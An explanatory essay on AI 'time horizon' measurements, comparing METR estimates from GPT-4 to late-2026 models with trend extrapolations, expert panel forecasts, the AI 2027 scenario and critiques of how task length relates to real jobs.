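OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The 50% horizon is 2.45 doublings longer than the 80% horizon, and an 80% chance of success means log-odds of ln 4 = 1.39, so β is about 1.39 / 2.45 = 0.57. The same curve gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of success on a one-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour task. Its 99% horizon would be about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

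A time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on each one. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A task's length is therefore not enough to tell whether AI can do it.

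### The latest estimates

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes at 50% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%; 25 minutes at 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours at 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours at 50% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

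The first four dates are when the models were released, and the last two are when the figures appeared. The last row comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal cites the news site The Information for the figure and for a doubling time of 3.6 months.

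Time horizon estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in both directions because of the choice of tasks, according to a research note from METR (2026). The uncertainty was much larger for Opus 4.6, which had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress even if horizons double every four months. In May, METR added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

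### Five hours, thirteen months

The usual extrapolation assumes that horizons double at a constant rate. If the best horizon was 5 hours in November 2025 and doubles every d months, then after m months it is

5 × 2^(m/d) hours.

The end of 2026 is 13 months later. By then, task length would reach 18 hours if it doubled every seven months, or 48 hours if it doubled every four. If the true starting point was anywhere between half and double the estimate, the first forecast could be from 9 to 36 hours and the second from 24 to 95.

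The data available at the time did not settle which rate to use. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a long-run doubling time of 196 days. Forecasters had to decide whether the faster pace of 2025 would last.

On 14 January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra reasoned that the long-run trend implied task lengths of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, then raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

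Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but the model had also solved 14 of METR's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Her new guess for the end of the year was a horizon of over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

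Later results fall between her two forecasts. If "about a work week" means 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra had reached the top of her January range by November. For that month, the seven-month rule gives 16 hours and the four-month rule gives 40. Her March guess looks too high, since 40 hours in late November would grow to only about 52 by the end of December at the latest doubling time. But METR could still publish a much higher figure for a newer model, and the work-week figure is a rough, second-hand number from a different set of tasks.

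The March revision also shows how much one noisy estimate can change a forecast. The four-month rule gives 78 hours for the end of the year when it starts from 12 hours in February, but 48 when it starts from 5 hours in November. Most of the difference comes from the February estimate, whose confidence interval included 5.3 hours.

### A panel's forecast and a rule of thumb

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

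On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published its 80% figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. That passed the public's median and came within 18 minutes of the experts', with more than seven months to go. No later 80% figure confirms that a model has passed the other two medians, but one probably has. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon. At that ratio, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 7 hours.

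Simple rules can answer the same question. Doubling every seven months, the long-run trend, takes task length from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of December, the same as the experts' median. Doubling every four months, the faster pace of the previous two years, gives 6.4 hours. The experts' forecast was therefore no worse than the long-run trend, but it didn't reflect the recent acceleration.

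Their longer-range forecast is later than both trends imply. Asked when AI would first achieve 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more, the median expert gave a 50% chance of 2030 or earlier, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings from the Mythos Preview figure. AI would get there around October 2026 at the four-month rate, or around February 2027 at the seven-month rate. The median expert must have expected growth to slow sharply, or doubted that anyone would measure such a result.

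### AI 2027 at 65%, then five months ahead

The most discussed use of time horizons is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over more and more of AI research, which speeds up progress until machines far surpass people. The scenario's time horizons therefore grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

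Progress was at first slower than the scenario predicted. Just after GPT-5 scored an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's thread read the scenario's graph as showing four hours at the end of 2025, which would have required a doubling every six weeks. METR had still not reported four hours in May 2026. Another commenter noted that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on the software test SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. The best score at the end of that year was 80.9%. Early in 2026, the team that wrote the scenario graded its own 2025 predictions and estimated that progress on the measurable ones had been roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a development expected to take a year would take about eighteen months.

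The November 2026 update is far more favourable to the scenario, but it concerns a different quantity. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster AI was improving there. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises the result as about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

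From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In *AI 2027*, the speed-up does not get that large until five months later. The group, which includes Kokotajlo, now expects a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. That is roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI.

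The same evidence counts against the group's more recent forecasts. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November was below 4% in its most aggressive model. If the estimate is right, that forecast gets a logarithmic penalty of at least 3.2 nats, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%.

Lifland and colleagues reach their new date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", an AI's judgment about which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in staff's own estimates of how much AI raises their productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027. Several of these methods start from the same METR estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

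Outsiders can't check that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. At the bottom of METR's range, 1.3 times, the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of only 1.2 times.

### Which comparisons are fair?

A comparison between trends and experts is fair if both forecast the same quantity for the same date and are scored the same way. The 2022 tournament met all three conditions, and its individual participants failed to beat a simple trend rule, but few of its resolved questions concerned AI.

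The panel's forecast and the two doubling rules address the same question with the same deadline, but they can't be fully scored until the end of the year. Cotra's January forecast can't be either, and METR changed its tasks before the deadline. A longer list of tasks could raise or lower a model's measured horizon even if the model stayed the same. *AI 2027*'s grade of 65% compares its predictions only with outcomes, and neither that grade nor Todd's scorecard shows how a simple trend would have done on the same questions. The large surveys of AI researchers did not ask about time horizons, so the researchers' errors about mathematics or laundry are not evidence of who would forecast horizons better.

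On the two matched questions, the four-month rule is ahead so far, the seven-month rule is behind, and the experts are close to the seven-month rule. But choosing the four-month rule in January also took judgment, because forecasters had to decide that two years of fast progress were a better guide than the previous five years. Cotra started from the long-run trend and adjusted it in the right direction, but not far enough. The trend and expert forecasts therefore differed mainly in how much weight they gave to recent progress.

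### Where the trend line is weak

Those two readings differ because the trend has already changed speed. METR found in March 2025 that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. It has not fitted an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, because it sees no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so the data cannot rule out that the trend will level off later. One reason to expect slower growth is that labs could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used a small share of their computing power, but can't once it uses a large share.

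A defender of extrapolation can reply that a moderate change of speed causes only a limited error over short periods. Three doublings of task length take 630 days at the historical rate that ryan_greenblatt gives and 405 at the 2025 rate, so using the wrong rate shifts the forecast by about seven months. The error grows in proportion to the number of doublings, so the method is much less reliable for predicting when AI could do a year-long project.

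Errors in measuring how long people take on tasks affect estimates of AI time horizons more than estimates of how fast those horizons grow. If every horizon is 40% too short, for example, correcting the error raises them all by the same proportion and leaves the doubling time unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain completion times. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

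ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test one possible bias that would change the slope. If METR gave harder tasks to better engineers, those tasks took less time than an average engineer would have needed. Recent models' horizons would then be underestimated more than older models', and the true growth would be faster.

Task difficulty also doesn't rise steadily with task length. When Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relationship with a flexible one, they found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Their version predicted success better on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, but this didn't test forecasts of future models, since neither method uses release dates to estimate horizons. The flat stretch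 still gives forecasters a reason for caution, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising with length beyond 30 hours, the limit of METR's older task set, or levels off again.

Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive. In the set that METR introduced in January 2026, it had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks. By June it had run out of tasks that were hard enough. METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. A benchmark is "saturated" when models solve nearly everything on it. It still shows that a new model is good, but not how much better it is than the last one. METR's November set includes much longer tasks, but their lengths are estimates of how long people would take.

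Cotra raises a deeper problem with very long tasks. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one program error, but they can split up a month-long project, and they nearly always should split up a year-long one. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of almost any length, and the horizon would rise sharply. She doubts this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A colleague of hers has suggested measuring how long a task takes a whole team instead.

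### Crashing waves and rising tides

METR's steep curves suggest that as the horizon moves past a given task length, AI soon goes from rarely succeeding at tasks of that length to usually succeeding. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) calls this abrupt change a "crashing wave" and contrasts it with a "rising tide", in which AI gradually improves at short and long tasks alike.

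To find out which is more common, they had 41 language models attempt realistic examples of more than 6,000 tasks from the O*NET database of occupations. People with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9 in more than 60,000 evaluations. A rating of at least 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The evaluators also estimated how long each task would take a person.

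Success hardly depended on length. The fitted curve for all models together is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ t,

with t in minutes. For GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the log-odds fall by about 1.9 for each tenfold increase in length, seven times as steeply:

| Task length | GPT-5 on METR's tasks | All models on O*NET tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 58% | 62% |
| 15 hours | 18% | 56% |

With a curve this flat, a time horizon is close to meaningless. The formula gives a 50% horizon of 100 hours and an 80% horizon of less than three seconds. Ordinary progress also looks explosive when measured in hours. Mertens and colleagues report that the task length models could handle at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend. But each doubling corresponds to only about two percentage points more success. The best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about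 60% in spring 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

The two studies measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. METR's models must produce something that passes an automatic check, while the evaluators judged written answers, and a plausible answer to a long task may contain mistakes that only appear in use. The researchers also kept only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time, which removes some of the hardest work. Errors in the estimated durations would also flatten the curve by mixing long tasks with short ones. Still, in about half of the occupational groups, length made no statistically detectable difference to success. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR itself found little connection between length and success on tasks that involve understanding video.

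If AI becomes able to do a task suddenly, like a crashing wave, forecasters can give a fairly clear date. If it improves gradually, like a rising tide, the date depends on how reliable the AI has to be. Mertens and colleagues found that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If it halves every 2.5 years, a model that succeeds 70% of the time in late 2025 reaches 90% about four years later, but 99% only after about twelve years. They project a success rate of 88% to 97% by 2030 for minimally acceptable work, and 78% to 91% for work better than an average employee's. They regard this as a fast scenario because it assumes that progress continues at its recent pace.

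### From benchmark tasks to jobs

Epoch AI's objection that few jobs consist of the clean, easily marked tasks found in benchmarks also applies to time horizons, and METR largely agrees. The people who attempt METR's tasks don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or outside contractor could do in two hours. An experienced employee might need much less time, so an eight-hour horizon does not amount to a day of that employee's job. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

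The November update tested judgment more directly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These are only two tasks, but both resemble parts of research that have no answer key.

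At the other extreme, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively put the 50% horizon on certain easily checked software tasks at a month or more in March 2026, when METR's best estimate was 12 hours. A model's horizon can therefore vary greatly with how easy the work is to check.

METR expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude but to grow at similar rates. If so, a forecaster could use the difference in horizons to estimate how many years one kind of work lags another. A kind of work with horizons 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, which is a little over two years if horizons double every four months and almost four years if they double every seven.

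Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that growth rates are not similar. He compares extrapolated horizons with data OpenAI and Google have released about their staff's use of AI. By his ratios, the 80% horizon on real internal work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while an extrapolation for the best models in September gave 26.7 hours. When he compared the same models, the gap was 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. The gap with *AI 2027* was more than 110-fold, eleven days after the *AI 2027* team had declared reality five months ahead of their scenario. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied.

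The two verdicts on *AI 2027* concern different companies, and one is about how fast AI research is speeding up while the other is about the length of tasks. Naam derives his long horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They are not METR measurements, so an error in the conversion would change the ratios.

Part of the gap may come from requests that nobody could fulfil. Suppose 15% of the tasks that employees give to AI are impossible because essential information is missing. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the AI must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. If its success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, this stricter requirement makes the horizon 5.5 times shorter. That would reduce a 33-fold gap to a sixfold one, but it would not explain why the gap is growing unless impossible requests are becoming more common.
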